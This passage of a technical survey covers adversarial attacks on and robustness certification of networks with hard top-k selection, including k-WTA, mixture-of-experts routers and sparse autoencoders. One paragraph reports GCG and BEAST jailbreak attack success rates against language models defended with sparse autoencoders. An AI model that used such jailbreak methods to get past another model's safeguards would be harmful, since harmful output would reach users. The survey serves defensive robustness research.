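Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 perturbed inputs (10,000 pairs) per step, with σ = 8/255. After 100 steps, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 0% and the adversarially trained network had 0.16%. The attack requires about two million evaluations of the network per image.

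So many samples are necessary because the input has 3,072 values. If the averaged loss is nearly linear and there is no other noise, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(n/(n + 3,073)), where n is the number of pairs. This is 0.87 for 10,000 pairs and 0.18 for 100.

Tramèr and colleagues print a formula that averages the gradients at the perturbed points, but their text proposes finite differences in loss. A later evaluation also identifies the attack as NES, which needs only loss values. The two versions are equivalent for a smooth loss but not for one with jumps. In the one-dimensional example, averaging any number of gradients still gives −20. In a real network, the slopes of nearby plateaus differ, so their average can be useful even though it omits the jumps.

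The attack works because it averages the loss over many points near one image, which smooths out the jumps. Training works for much the same reason, since it adds up the loss over many images.

### Why k-WTA made adversarial training worse

Adversarial training normally gives a ReLU network substantial robustness (43.6% in the table above), but it gave the k-WTA network almost none. PGD, the attack used in training, seldom finds the worst perturbations of a k-WTA network, so the network trains mostly on weak perturbations and learns to resist only those.

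Stronger attacks could also lower the ReLU figure, but probably not to a similar level. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran 100 steps of PGD on an ordinary adversarially trained network and measured 48% accuracy. None of their six warning signs of a faulty attack appeared.

Two later evaluations confirm that k-WTA is weak and show how easily an attack can stop too early. Pintor and colleagues tested a k-WTA network on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The original attack left 67% accuracy. AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, left 35% with one loss function and 28% with another. Averaging over 2,000 noisy copies, taking more steps and keeping the best point found reduced accuracy to 9%. Some warning signs remained, so the network's true accuracy under attack may be lower than 9%.

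*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches combinations of attacks, loss functions and changes to the network. NES was already known to work on k-WTA, so the researchers excluded it from the search to test whether the program could find another attack. The attack it found reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network to 2.31% at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 5.40% for the standard AutoAttack.

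With perturbations of up to 4/255, two evaluations overestimated the robustness of an adversarially trained k-WTA network. AutoAttack left it with 64.9% accuracy, and the search program left it with 63.6%. When Yao and colleagues raised the time limit from at most 3 seconds per image and attack to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.7%. The stronger attack took 38 hours to run instead of 100 minutes.

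### Attacks without access to the weights

k-WTA does not help even when the attacker cannot see the network's weights. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, gave the attacker the training images and the ability to query the network for class labels. The attacker labels the images with these queries, trains a substitute network on them, attacks the substitute, and submits the resulting images to the real network. The table shows how many of these images each network still classified correctly on CIFAR-10. The attack on the substitute was MIM, a variant of PGD with momentum.

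| Information available to the attacker | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| All training images with their original labels, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Half of the training images, with queries | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| All training images, with queries | 25.9% | 13.5% |

k-WTA made no difference without queries and was clearly worse than no defence with them. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to the k-WTA network's lower clean accuracy, which they trace to differences between software libraries. But clean accuracy differed by only 5.3 points, less than half the smaller gap in the table. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, clean accuracy was almost equal, yet the k-WTA network was still 4.8 points worse under the same attack that used all training images and queries.

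These results also weaken the earlier evidence from VGG19. A transferred attack succeeds only if the two networks make similar mistakes, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Surviving such an attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust.

### A testing procedure

These evaluations suggest six tests for any network with hard selection, including mixture-of-experts models. The first and last need only a few images and can expose a problem before a long attack begins.

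1. Plot the loss along a line from the input, in the gradient direction and in a random one. The spacing must be much finer than the perturbation budget, or the plateaus will not be visible. Flat stretches separated by jumps mean that the gradient is unreliable. Pintor and colleagues turn this into a number by sampling 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and raising a warning if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. All ten k-WTA images they checked triggered it. A gradient of exactly zero is another warning, and is what a bare top-k mask produces.

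2. Raise the number of steps to several hundred and restart from several random points. If accuracy keeps falling, the search has not converged. Pintor and colleagues compare the best loss so far with its value ten steps earlier and ask for more steps if the improvement is at least 1% of the total range. The attack should also return the best point it found. Four popular libraries returned the last one, and in the original k-WTA attack this discarded a successful adversarial example for 23% of the images.

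3. Average over random perturbations, using differences in loss where jumps are frequent. If this succeeds on images that survived plain PGD, the plain result reflected masking. If it fails, the estimate may be too noisy, so two estimates with fresh noise should point in similar directions. It is also worth trying several values of σ, because a very small one stays on a single plateau and a very large one blurs the features that separate the classes.

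4. Substitute a smooth backward pass. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real network forwards but uses the derivative of a smoother function when computing gradients. A large drop in accuracy means that the original gradient was hiding adversarial examples.

5. Run attacks that use only the network's scores or only its predicted labels. A gradient attack has more information, so it should do at least as well. If a query-based attack finds adversarial examples that it missed, the gradients are masked. Attacks that use only labels are a useful addition, since a network can also hide small changes in its scores, for example by rounding them.

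6. Increase the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. With a budget of 1, every image is allowed. Any accuracy above these limits comes from a failed search. The original k-WTA attack failed on four of ten images even without a limit, and the improved attack still failed on two.

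For the fourth test, a top-k activation needs a replacement that gives unselected entries a nonzero gradient. One option multiplies each entry y_i by a soft mask, sigmoid((y_i − τ)/T), where τ is the midpoint between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest values and T controls the smoothness. For (4, 1, 3, 2.99) with k = 2, τ is 2.995. The true derivative is 1 for the entry 3 and 0 for the entry 2.99. With T = 0.1 and τ held fixed, the substitute derivative is about 8 for both, so the attacker can see from the gradient that a small increase could switch on the unselected entry.

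An attack that fails with one substitute is little evidence that a network is robust, because the best substitute depends on the layer. Yao and colleagues tried three substitutes against a defence that converts pixel values into a discrete code. The defended network's accuracy fell to 18.5% when the attack treated the conversion as the identity, 8.9% when it used a trained linear layer, and 3.7% when it used a small trained network. For defences based on image compression, the identity worked best.

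The sixth test checks both the attack and the network. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD with no limit on perturbation size against six published robust classifiers, and it failed on some images for each classifier. Such a failure means the reported accuracy may be too high, but it does not show that the network relies on masking. Passing all six tests does not prove robustness either.

### Recent defences with threshold and sparse layers

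Spiking neural networks pose the same problem, because their neurons send a signal only when an internal value crosses a threshold. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) reports results for such a network on Tiny ImageNet with 90% of its connections removed. At 4/255, an existing attack for spiking networks left 15.7% accuracy, but an ensemble of PGD attacks left 9.2%, so the existing attack overstated the network's robustness. Even a one-step version of the ensemble left only 14.7%.

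Sparse layers have also returned as a defence for language models. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder into each of six models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce harmful output. The autoencoder rewrites an internal vector as a much longer one that is mostly zeros, then reconstructs the original from it. GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose extra prompt tokens, succeeded in a median of 55.0% of cases on the original models and 19.1% on the modified ones. For BEAST, which needs no gradients, success fell from 19.4% to 9.7%.

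The fifth test shows no sign of masking here, because the gradient attack remains the stronger of the two attacks and the defence also makes the other attack less successful. The autoencoders in this comparison use ReLU, which is continuous, so the result does not show that jumps help.

Saiyed and colleagues also varied the sparsity in one model. Prompts optimized against the original model succeeded in 21.2% of cases with 310 active features and in 0.9% with 11. These were transferred attacks, which k-WTA also appeared to resist, so attacking the sparsest version directly could succeed much more often. An autoencoder that selects features with hard top-k would add discontinuities, so plain GCG results would need the same checks as PGD results on k-WTA.

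## Measuring and reducing the effect of a changed top-k selection

A perturbation can change which experts a router selects without changing the prediction. The damage depends on how often the selection changes and how far the output moves when it does. A network whose selection changes constantly can still be robust if its experts agree near the boundaries between them, but when experts disagree strongly, a single change can be enough to cause an error, even if changes are rare.

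### Selection changes and output jumps

The usual measure of selection change is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard overlap. It divides the number of experts selected both before and after the perturbation by the number selected in either case. How much change an IoU value indicates depends on k, because replacing one expert lowers the IoU to 1/3 when the router selects two experts but only to 7/9 (about 0.78) when it selects eight.

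As shown earlier, a swap between two tied experts moves the layer's output by p · ‖f_i(x) − f_j(x)‖, where p is the weight of each and f_i(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose the softmax weights of four experts are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the router keeps the top two without rescaling their weights. The second and third experts tie for the second slot. If their outputs are (3, 0) and (0, 4), which are 5 apart, the swap moves the layer's output by 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the third expert's output were (3, 0.5) instead, the swap would move the layer's output by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

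Many routers rescale the kept weights to sum to 1. Here, this means dividing by 0.7, which raises the first jump from 1 to 1.43.

Later layers can enlarge or shrink a jump. To measure its effect on the final output, one can run the network twice on the same perturbed input, once with normal routing and once with the experts and routing weights fixed to those from the clean input. The difference between the two outputs is the contribution of the changed routing.

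### A Lipschitz bound for smooth mixtures

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analyse a smooth mixture, which runs every expert and has no jumps. Its output is f(x) = Σ p_i(x) f_i(x), where the weights p_i(x) are the softmax of linear scores w_i·x. A change in x moves both the expert outputs and the weights. The gradient of p_i is p_i(w_i − w̄), where w̄ = Σ p_j w_j is the average router vector. The product rule then gives

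L ≤ max_i L_i + sup_x ‖Σ p_i(x) f_i(x) (w_i − w̄(x))‖,

where L_i is the Lipschitz constant of expert i. For two experts with weights p and 1 − p, the norm in the second term is

p(1 − p) · ‖f_1(x) − f_2(x)‖ · ‖w_1 − w_2‖.

The term is largest at a tie, where p(1 − p) = 1/4. If the experts' outputs are 5 apart and the router vectors are 2 apart, the term is 2.5 at a tie and 0.9 when p = 0.9. Multiplying the router vectors by ten makes the choice sharper but raises the value at a tie to 25. As the vectors are scaled up further, the router approaches hard selection and the value at a tie grows without bound.

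The supremum can also be infinite for a smooth mixture. If an input grows along the boundary between two linear experts, p stays at 1/2 while the difference between their outputs can grow without bound. Puigcerver and colleagues argue that large inputs usually give one expert nearly all the weight, which makes the term vanish, but this doesn't happen along the boundary. A finite constant may therefore require bounded inputs.

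The experts in a mixture can still have smaller Lipschitz constants than a dense model, because each has to fit only part of the data. Puigcerver and colleagues prove this for linear experts with fixed routing. If the inputs of E experts lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces, the dense model's weight vector is the sum of the experts' weight vectors, which are orthogonal. If these vectors have equal length, each expert's Lipschitz constant is 1/√E of the dense model's, or a quarter with 16 experts.

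The dense model can also have the smaller Lipschitz constant. If two experts receive opposite inputs with the same nonzero labels, the best dense linear model is zero everywhere and has a Lipschitz constant of 0, while each expert needs a nonzero slope. Neither comparison includes the jumps in output that occur when the selection changes, because the routing is fixed.

### Experiments with vision models

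Puigcerver and colleagues then attacked V-MoE, an image classifier that selects 2 of 32 experts for each image patch in every second feedforward layer. They compared it with ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with the same backbone but no experts. They trained both on JFT-300M, a private collection of images that can each have several labels, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

Under a 40-step PGD attack, V-MoE had lower error than the dense model on both datasets over a wide range of ℓ∞ perturbation sizes. It also kept its advantage on ImageNet after adversarial training. Part of the advantage existed before any attack, since V-MoE's error on clean ImageNet images was 17.8% and the dense model's was 19.3%.

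Puigcerver and colleagues describe the two models as using equal computation, but V-MoE needed 12.4 billion operations per image and the dense model 8.9 billion. They also trained a larger dense model, which roughly matched V-MoE's accuracy and robustness but needed 17.9 billion operations. V-MoE was therefore more robust for the computation it used, although the comparison with the smaller dense model overstates the advantage.

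The attacks changed many expert choices. Puigcerver and colleagues measured the routing change as 1 minus the average IoU. In layer 1, this measure reached a maximum of about 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under 100 steps of AutoPGD. With two experts per patch, a value of 0.5 means that between 50% and 75% of the patches lost at least one expert. Yet AutoPGD was only slightly more damaging than PGD. For example, at a perturbation size of 0.001 on JFT-300M, the dense model's error was 74.4% under PGD and 75.7% under AutoPGD, and V-MoE still had a lower error than the dense model.

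Puigcerver and colleagues conclude that experts probably give similar outputs near the boundaries between them. Small expert weights could also explain the result, as could the residual connection that carries each patch's values past the expert layer. Sending the attacked images through the experts chosen for the original images, and measuring how much the output changes, would test the combined effect of these three factors. Comparing the experts' outputs near the boundaries would test whether they are similar.

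On ImageNet, all versions with more than two experts were about equally robust to attack. On JFT-300M, robustness improved with more experts, up to 16. This is consistent with some experts becoming redundant after fine-tuning.

### Attacks on the router and an expert together

The V-MoE results do not rule out stronger attacks. The PGD attack took 40 steps of size ε/40, so it could reach the edge of the budget at a pixel only if every step moved that pixel in the same direction. AutoPGD avoids this problem by adjusting its step size, but it still follows gradients that do not reflect the jump at a swap. Neither attack averages differences in loss over noisy copies of the input, the method that defeated k-WTA.

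Puigcerver and colleagues also tried to disrupt the balance of work among the experts by adding the router's load-balancing loss to the attack objective, but this gave no significant advantage. An attacker can succeed without overloading any expert, by sending an image to an expert that misclassifies it.

Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this more direct attack in *Robust CurveMoE*. Each expert layer in their classifier has four experts, one each for clean images and ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, and the router picks one. The attack makes an ℓ∞ perturbation that maximizes the ℓ1 expert's classification loss while pushing the router towards that expert.

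The researchers varied how specialized the experts could be. A tolerance of 10 allows an expert whose worst accuracy across the three norms is up to ten points below the best candidate's. Both attacks in the table use ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Data | Tolerance | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 points | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 points | 21.5% | 10.0% |
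| CIFAR-100 | 10 points | 22.3% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 points | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 points | 42.9% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 points | 47.5% | 15.7% |

AutoAttack, normally a strong test, ranks the networks in the wrong order. The ImageNet-100 network that does best under AutoAttack does by far the worst under the joint attack. Even with the strictest tolerance, the joint attack finds adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. V-MoE's experts were not trained for different norms and may be less specialized, so the joint attack could be less effective against V-MoE. Until someone tries it there, V-MoE's accuracy under PGD and AutoPGD is only an upper bound on its robustness.

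### Why average expert usage is not enough

In *FaceMoE*, Narayan and Patel (2026) claim that routing in their face recognition network is stable under attack. The network selects two of three experts for each image patch. Under FGSM, PGD and MIM, each expert received between 32.6% and 34.6% of the assignments, close to an equal share.

These averages cannot show that individual patches keep their experts. Suppose a third of the patches use experts A and B, a third use B and C, and a third use C and A. If an attack moved each group to the next pair, and the last group to the first pair, every patch would lose an expert, but each expert would still receive a third of the assignments. Training also included a load-balancing loss, which encourages equal shares whether or not individual assignments are stable.

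The attacks were mild, lowering the share of faces matched to the right person from 76.2% to between 73.4% and 74.9%. In a separate test, Narayan and Patel deliberately switched the experts, and accuracy fell to 69.7%. A version with random assignment reached 75.4%, so how much accuracy falls depends strongly on how the selection changes. The IoU for each patch would show whether the attacks changed the selection.

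### Bounded router scores

One way to make selection changes rarer is to limit how quickly the router's scores can change. The usual score is the dot product of a token vector and an expert vector, which grows with the length of both. Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, first map each token to a two-dimensional vector q. Each expert has one or more vectors k_i in the same plane, and the score is

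φ(‖q‖) · ψ(‖k_i‖) · cos θ_i,

where θ_i is the angle between q and k_i. The factor φ levels off for long token vectors, and ψ reduces the influence of the expert vector's length. The router then applies ordinary top-k selection.

Yang and colleagues trained versions of the language model OLMoE with different routers and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to the router inputs. The two-dimensional routers in the table have one vector per expert.

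| Router | Tokens that kept their top expert | Overlap of the top eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.4% | 0.968 |
| Linear with bounded scores | 98.5% | 0.981 |
| Two-dimensional with dot products | 67.3% | 0.831 |
| Two-dimensional with bounded scores | 98.5% | 0.992 |

The improvement from 67.3% to 98.5% is relative to a fragile variant of the new router. Compared with the standard linear router, the gain for the top expert is about one percentage point. The gain for the whole set is larger, with overlap rising from 0.968 to 0.992. If no token lost more than one expert, the share of tokens that lost one fell from 14% to 4%.

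This test used random noise at the router, so it does not measure resistance to an attack on the model's input. The models were also trained separately, and the same noise may be larger relative to one router's inputs than to another's.

A bounded score is not necessarily Lipschitz. Yang and colleagues prove their Lipschitz bound only for token vectors whose length stays above a positive minimum, because the angle can change abruptly near zero. With their settings for the language model and an expert vector (1, 0), moving q from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0) changes the score from about 1 to about −1. That change is about 100 times the distance q moved, and the ratio grows without limit as the two points get closer to zero.

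As with the output margin, a smaller Lipschitz constant helps only if the selection gap does not shrink with it. When the selection changes, bounded scores do not reduce the distance between the experts' outputs.

### Damage from route changes under quantization

Gu measured the effect on the final output directly, using the simulated 4-bit attention cache described earlier. Gu ran OLMoE with the clean and the quantized cache, pairing each cache with the expert choices from each run. Changed routing accounted for about 31% of the extra loss from quantization (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%), and for 43% on text reserved for a final test.

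The effect of a route change also depended on the rest of the computation. In one set of runs, the changed routes added 0.0175 nats to the loss per token with a quantized cache, but only 0.0092 when Gu used them in the otherwise clean computation. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. A test that changes only the routing can therefore underestimate how much the changed routes increase the loss.

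Many of the route changes caused by quantization reduced the loss. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, harmful changes added 0.204 to the loss and helpful ones removed 0.182, cancelling about nine tenths of the damage. Unlike rounding errors, an attacker would favour harmful changes, so the small net effect of quantization is weak evidence that route changes would be harmless under attack.

Gu also tested two models with and without rescaling the kept weights. The damage through routing was 7 to 10 times larger without rescaling. The jump formula alone suggests the opposite, because rescaling increases the weight p of a swapped expert, but the formula describes a single tie, and without rescaling the total weight of the selected experts can change too. Each model was also trained with only one of the two settings, so the result is a poor guide to which setting to choose for a new model.

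The share of damage is uncertain. With a real 4-bit cache instead of a simulated one, the estimate was 19%, with an interval from −11% to 39%. Gu found no clear loss of accuracy on 500 science questions under simulated quantization.

### Selection changes in sparse autoencoders

Top-k sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers use the few features that these autoencoders keep active to try to interpret a language model's internal vectors. If small changes in wording change which features are active, the interpretation is unreliable even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

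In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on one text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare features in GPT-2, this rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% when k rose from 32 to 128, while the share of examples with a selection gap below 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%. A feature's own distance from the cutoff was a good predictor of whether it would drop out: 94.1% of the closest features did, compared with 0.6% of the furthest.

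Some of these losses are continuous. The autoencoder applies a ReLU after the selection, and when k is large, the k-th score is often negative. Top-k then removes only features that the ReLU would have set to zero anyway, so a feature's activation falls continuously to zero as its score does. Huang and colleagues reduced the abrupt losses by training active features to stay ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases, which raised the share of rare features that stayed active by 8.8 percentage points.

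Deliberate edits change the selected features more than paraphrases do. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added a single token, which reduced the overlap with the original features to roughly 20–30%. Linear classifiers applied to the model's internal vector still correctly classified the topic or sentiment of almost all the texts.

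JumpReLU autoencoders were also fragile. Li and colleagues found that replacing a word with a synonym left 66% overlap in a top-k autoencoder for Llama3-8B and 69–73% in JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, so features do not compete for k places, but a feature still jumps when it crosses its threshold. Competition between features is therefore not the only cause of instability. These results do not show how a continuous activation would compare.

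### Dense mixtures and temperature

A smooth mixture removes the jumps by running every expert. For a layer like those in V-MoE, this means running 32 experts per patch instead of 2, which takes 16 times as much expert computation. The router divides its scores by a temperature T before applying the softmax, and a lower T puts more of the weight on the highest-scoring experts. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of this scaled softmax is 1/(2T), so it rises from 0.5 at T = 1 to 50 at T = 0.01.

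Temperature can smooth ranks in the same way. A soft rank replaces each comparison between two entries by a sigmoid:

r_i = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} sigmoid((x_j − x_i)/T).

For (3, 2.99) and T = 0.1, the soft ranks are 1.475 and 1.525. If the second entry rises to 3.01, each soft rank changes by 0.05, whereas each hard rank changes by 1. For n entries, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the soft ranks is n/(4T), attained when all entries tie. With 64 experts and T = 0.1 the constant is 160, so larger inputs may need a higher temperature.

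*Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization* (2025) argues that soft sorting is incompatible with stable rank normalization. Rank normalization replaces each value in a vector with its rank, so a strictly increasing transformation of the values should not change the result. Soft ranks can change under such a transformation because they depend on the gaps between values. With T = 1, the vector (1, 0) has soft ranks 1.27 and 1.73, but (10, 0) has soft ranks of almost exactly 1 and 2.

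Adjusting T to the spread of the values would fix this example but wouldn't help with transformations that change the relative gaps, such as cubing. Any function that depends only on order is either constant or not Lipschitz, by the earlier scaling argument. A designer who needs exact invariance therefore has to accept jumps and give up the certificate.

### The cost of sharp selection

A soft selection that agrees with the hard one wherever the choice is clear must change quickly where the choice is close. If a map equals the hard top-1 mask whenever the selection gap is at least g, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at least 1/g.

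1. Take the inputs (g, 0) and (0, g). Both have a selection gap of g, so F must return (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second.
2. The inputs are √2·g apart and the outputs are √2 apart.
3. The ratio is √2/(√2·g) = 1/g.

Adding entries equal to zero extends the proof to any number of experts. The constant must be at least 10 for a gap of 0.1 to be decisive, and at least 1,000 for a gap of 0.001.

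Dividing the scores by g and then applying sparsemax attains this bound. Sparsemax projects its input to the nearest vector whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. This projection never increases ℓ2 distances, so the combined map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/g. It returns the hard mask exactly when the largest score leads the second largest by at least g.

The required Lipschitz constant is larger if the map must return the selected values themselves. For a large number a, the inputs (a, a − g) and (a − g, a) are √2·g apart, but the outputs (a, 0) and (0, a) are √2·a apart, a ratio of a/g. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no Lipschitz map over all inputs can match the hard top-1 values whenever the gap is at least g. A finite constant requires bounded input values or a selection that also changes the values it keeps.

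In a mixture of experts, the effect of a changed selection also depends on the experts. If two experts' outputs are a distance D apart, any gate that switches fully between them as the scores go from (g, 0) to (0, g) moves the layer's output by D. The layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to the scores is therefore at least D/(√2·g), which is about 35 for D = 5 and g = 0.1. Training the experts to agree near their boundary lowers D, so the gate can switch just as sharply with a smaller constant, but experts that agreed everywhere would add no capacity.

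### A continuous gate with at most k experts

The threshold gate introduced earlier weights each expert by how far its score exceeds the (k+1)-th largest:

h_j(y) = max(y_j − y_(k+1), 0).

It is continuous and never runs more than k experts, because at most k scores can be larger than y_(k+1).

The gate's Lipschitz constant is 2 in ℓ∞, as shown earlier, and √(k+1) in ℓ2. In a region where the order of the scores stays the same, each of the k outputs is one of the top k scores minus y_(k+1). The Jacobian J therefore satisfies JJᵀ = I + 11ᵀ on these k outputs, where 1 is the vector of k ones. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is k + 1, so the largest singular value of J is √(k+1). Because the gate is continuous and piecewise linear, this is also its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

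The worst perturbation raises all k selected scores equally and lowers the highest unselected score by k times as much. With k = 2, changing the scores from (4, 1, 3, 2) to (4.1, 1, 3.1, 1.8) changes the output from (2, 0, 1, 0) to (2.3, 0, 1.3, 0). The input moves by 0.245 and the output by 0.424, a ratio of √3. With k = 8, the Lipschitz constant is 3.

The gate gives an expert little weight when its lead is small, even if the hard version would use it fully. To recover the hard mask for clear choices, a designer can divide the result by g and cap it at 1:

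min(1, max(y_j − y_(k+1), 0)/g).

This gate equals the hard top-k mask whenever the selection gap is at least g, and its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is √(k+1)/g. For k = 1 the constant is √2/g, which is √2 times the general lower bound. The extra factor is unavoidable if at most one expert may run for any input. A continuous gate with at most one nonzero weight has to pass through zero on the way from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so its output travels a distance of at least 2 instead of √2. The input still travels √2·g, so the gate's constant is at least √2/g.

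The next table compares substitutes for the top-1 mask that give the best expert all or nearly all of the weight at a gap of 0.1. The softmax temperatures are chosen so that this weight is at least 99%.

| Gate | Weight of the best expert at a gap of 0.1 | ℓ2 constant | Experts that run near a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard top-1 mask | 1 | None | 1 |
| Softmax, 2 experts, T = 0.022 | 0.99 | 23 | All |
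| Softmax, 64 experts, T = 0.011 | At least 0.99 | 44 | All |
| Sparsemax of the scores divided by 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Those close to the top score |
| Capped threshold gate, g = 0.1 | 1 | 14 | At most 1 |

Sparsemax has the smallest Lipschitz constant, but the number of experts it runs varies. The capped threshold gate suits a system with a fixed limit on computation, if the network still works with a total weight near zero when the scores tie. In a transformer, the residual connection then still carries the token past the layer.

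The weights should not then be rescaled to sum to 1. For k = 1, rescaling would divide the only nonzero weight by itself, which gives 1 however small the lead and restores the hard mask. For larger k, it would restore a jump where more than k scores tie for the top. Switching back to ordinary top-k selection after training with a soft gate also restores the jumps, so robustness tests and certificates must use the deployed network's gate.

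## Certifying networks that contain hard top-k selection

Hard top-k selection is discontinuous at ties, so a network that contains it generally has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The margin formula then gives a certified radius of zero at every input, including those far from a tie.

A network whose output can jump when its top-k selection changes can still be certified in two ways. One is to prove that the selection stays the same near a particular input, then certify the network with that selection held fixed. The other is randomized smoothing, which replaces the network with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. The vote shares change gradually with the input, even where the original network's output jumps.

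### Certifying the selection and the fixed network

Suppose a router has a selection gap of 0.3 at some input, and its scores are 2-Lipschitz in ℓ2. The classifier's output margin is 1.0, and its class scores are 4-Lipschitz as long as the selected experts stay the same.

1. By the selection-gap lemma, the selected set cannot change under a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.3/(√2 · 2) = 0.106.
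2. With that set held fixed, the margin formula gives a radius of 0.707 × 1.0/4 = 0.177.
3. Below 0.106, the real network runs the same experts as the fixed one, so it gives the same output and predicts the same class. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.106.

The set of experts is fixed here, but their weights still vary with the input, and the constant of 4 must account for that. This constant only has to hold within 0.106 of the input, so local bounds are enough, and local bounds are usually much smaller than global ones.

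The result can be too cautious, because a different selection may lead to the same prediction. A certifier can sometimes certify a larger radius by checking every selection that could occur. Suppose the router in the example picks one expert, the runner-up trails by 0.3, and all others trail by at least 0.6. None of the others can be selected below a radius of 0.6/(√2 · 2) = 0.212, so within that radius the network runs either the top expert or the runner-up. If the network with the runner-up predicts the same class with a margin of 0.9 and the same Lipschitz constant of 4, its radius is 0.9/(√2 · 4) = 0.159. Both networks keep the prediction up to 0.159, so that is the certified radius.

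Exact verifiers use the same case-splitting for max-pooling, and the computation grows in the same way. If a layer selects six of ten experts, that layer alone has 210 possible selections.

### Several routing layers

With several routers, the proof goes through the layers in order. The first router's selection is stable within its radius. With that selection fixed, the second router's scores are a continuous function of the input, so the same lemma applies to them, and so on. The certified radius is the smallest of the margin radius and the values

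γ_l / (√2 · L_l)

for all routing layers l. Here γ_l is the selection gap in layer l, and L_l is the Lipschitz constant from the network's input to that router's scores, with the earlier selections fixed. This constant tends to grow with depth. In the example, a second router with the same gap of 0.3 but a constant of 8 would reduce the certified radius from 0.106 to 0.027.

Language models are much harder to certify this way because they route every token separately. A model with 40 routing layers makes 40,000 selections for a text of 1,000 tokens, and the smallest gap can limit the whole certificate. If the gaps were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, the smallest would average 0.0000075. Replacing a word also moves its embedding by a fixed distance, which would usually be much larger than such a radius.

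The method is more practical when a single router chooses between whole networks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes a 2021 design by Mueller and colleagues in which a deterministically certified router sends each input to either a standard network or a robust one.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives that class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above 1/2, the vote stays the same for every perturbation with

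‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The network enters this formula only through p. To see why its jumps don't matter, consider the set of all noisy inputs that the network assigns to the winning class. Perturbing the input by δ shifts the noise distribution by δ, and the probability of this set can fall from p to no less than

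Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This holds for any set, however irregular its boundary. The bound stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below the radius. The worst case is a set with a single flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

In one dimension, that worst case is a step function. Suppose a network returns class A below 1 and class B from 1 upwards, and the input is 0.7. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy stays below 1 with probability Φ(0.3/0.5) = Φ(0.6) = 0.726. The certified radius is 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.726) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is exactly the distance to the jump. For a general threshold t,

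σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ((t − x)/σ)) = t − x,

so the result is the same for every σ.

A mixture of experts needs no special treatment. The network routes each noisy copy of the input separately, and the certifier only counts the predicted classes, so it does not require selection gaps or Lipschitz constants.

### The limits of smoothing

The certificate covers the vote, which can differ from the network's own prediction. Suppose the network returns B for inputs between 0.695 and 0.705 and A everywhere else. At 0.7 with σ = 0.5, only 0.8% of the noisy copies fall in the B interval, so the vote returns A with a certified radius of about 1.2. Anyone who relies on the certificate therefore has to deploy the vote, which takes more computation than the single network.

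The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the certifier estimates p from a finite sample. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is only 3.8σ. Zhang and colleagues give 100,000 as an example of the number needed for a single image.

Smoothing is weaker in ℓ∞, because an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d for an input with d values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3/255 to each value in a 32×32 colour image, but only 0.33/255 in a 224×224 one. Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates at radii above the order of 1/√d.

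### Certifying a router and an expert by smoothing

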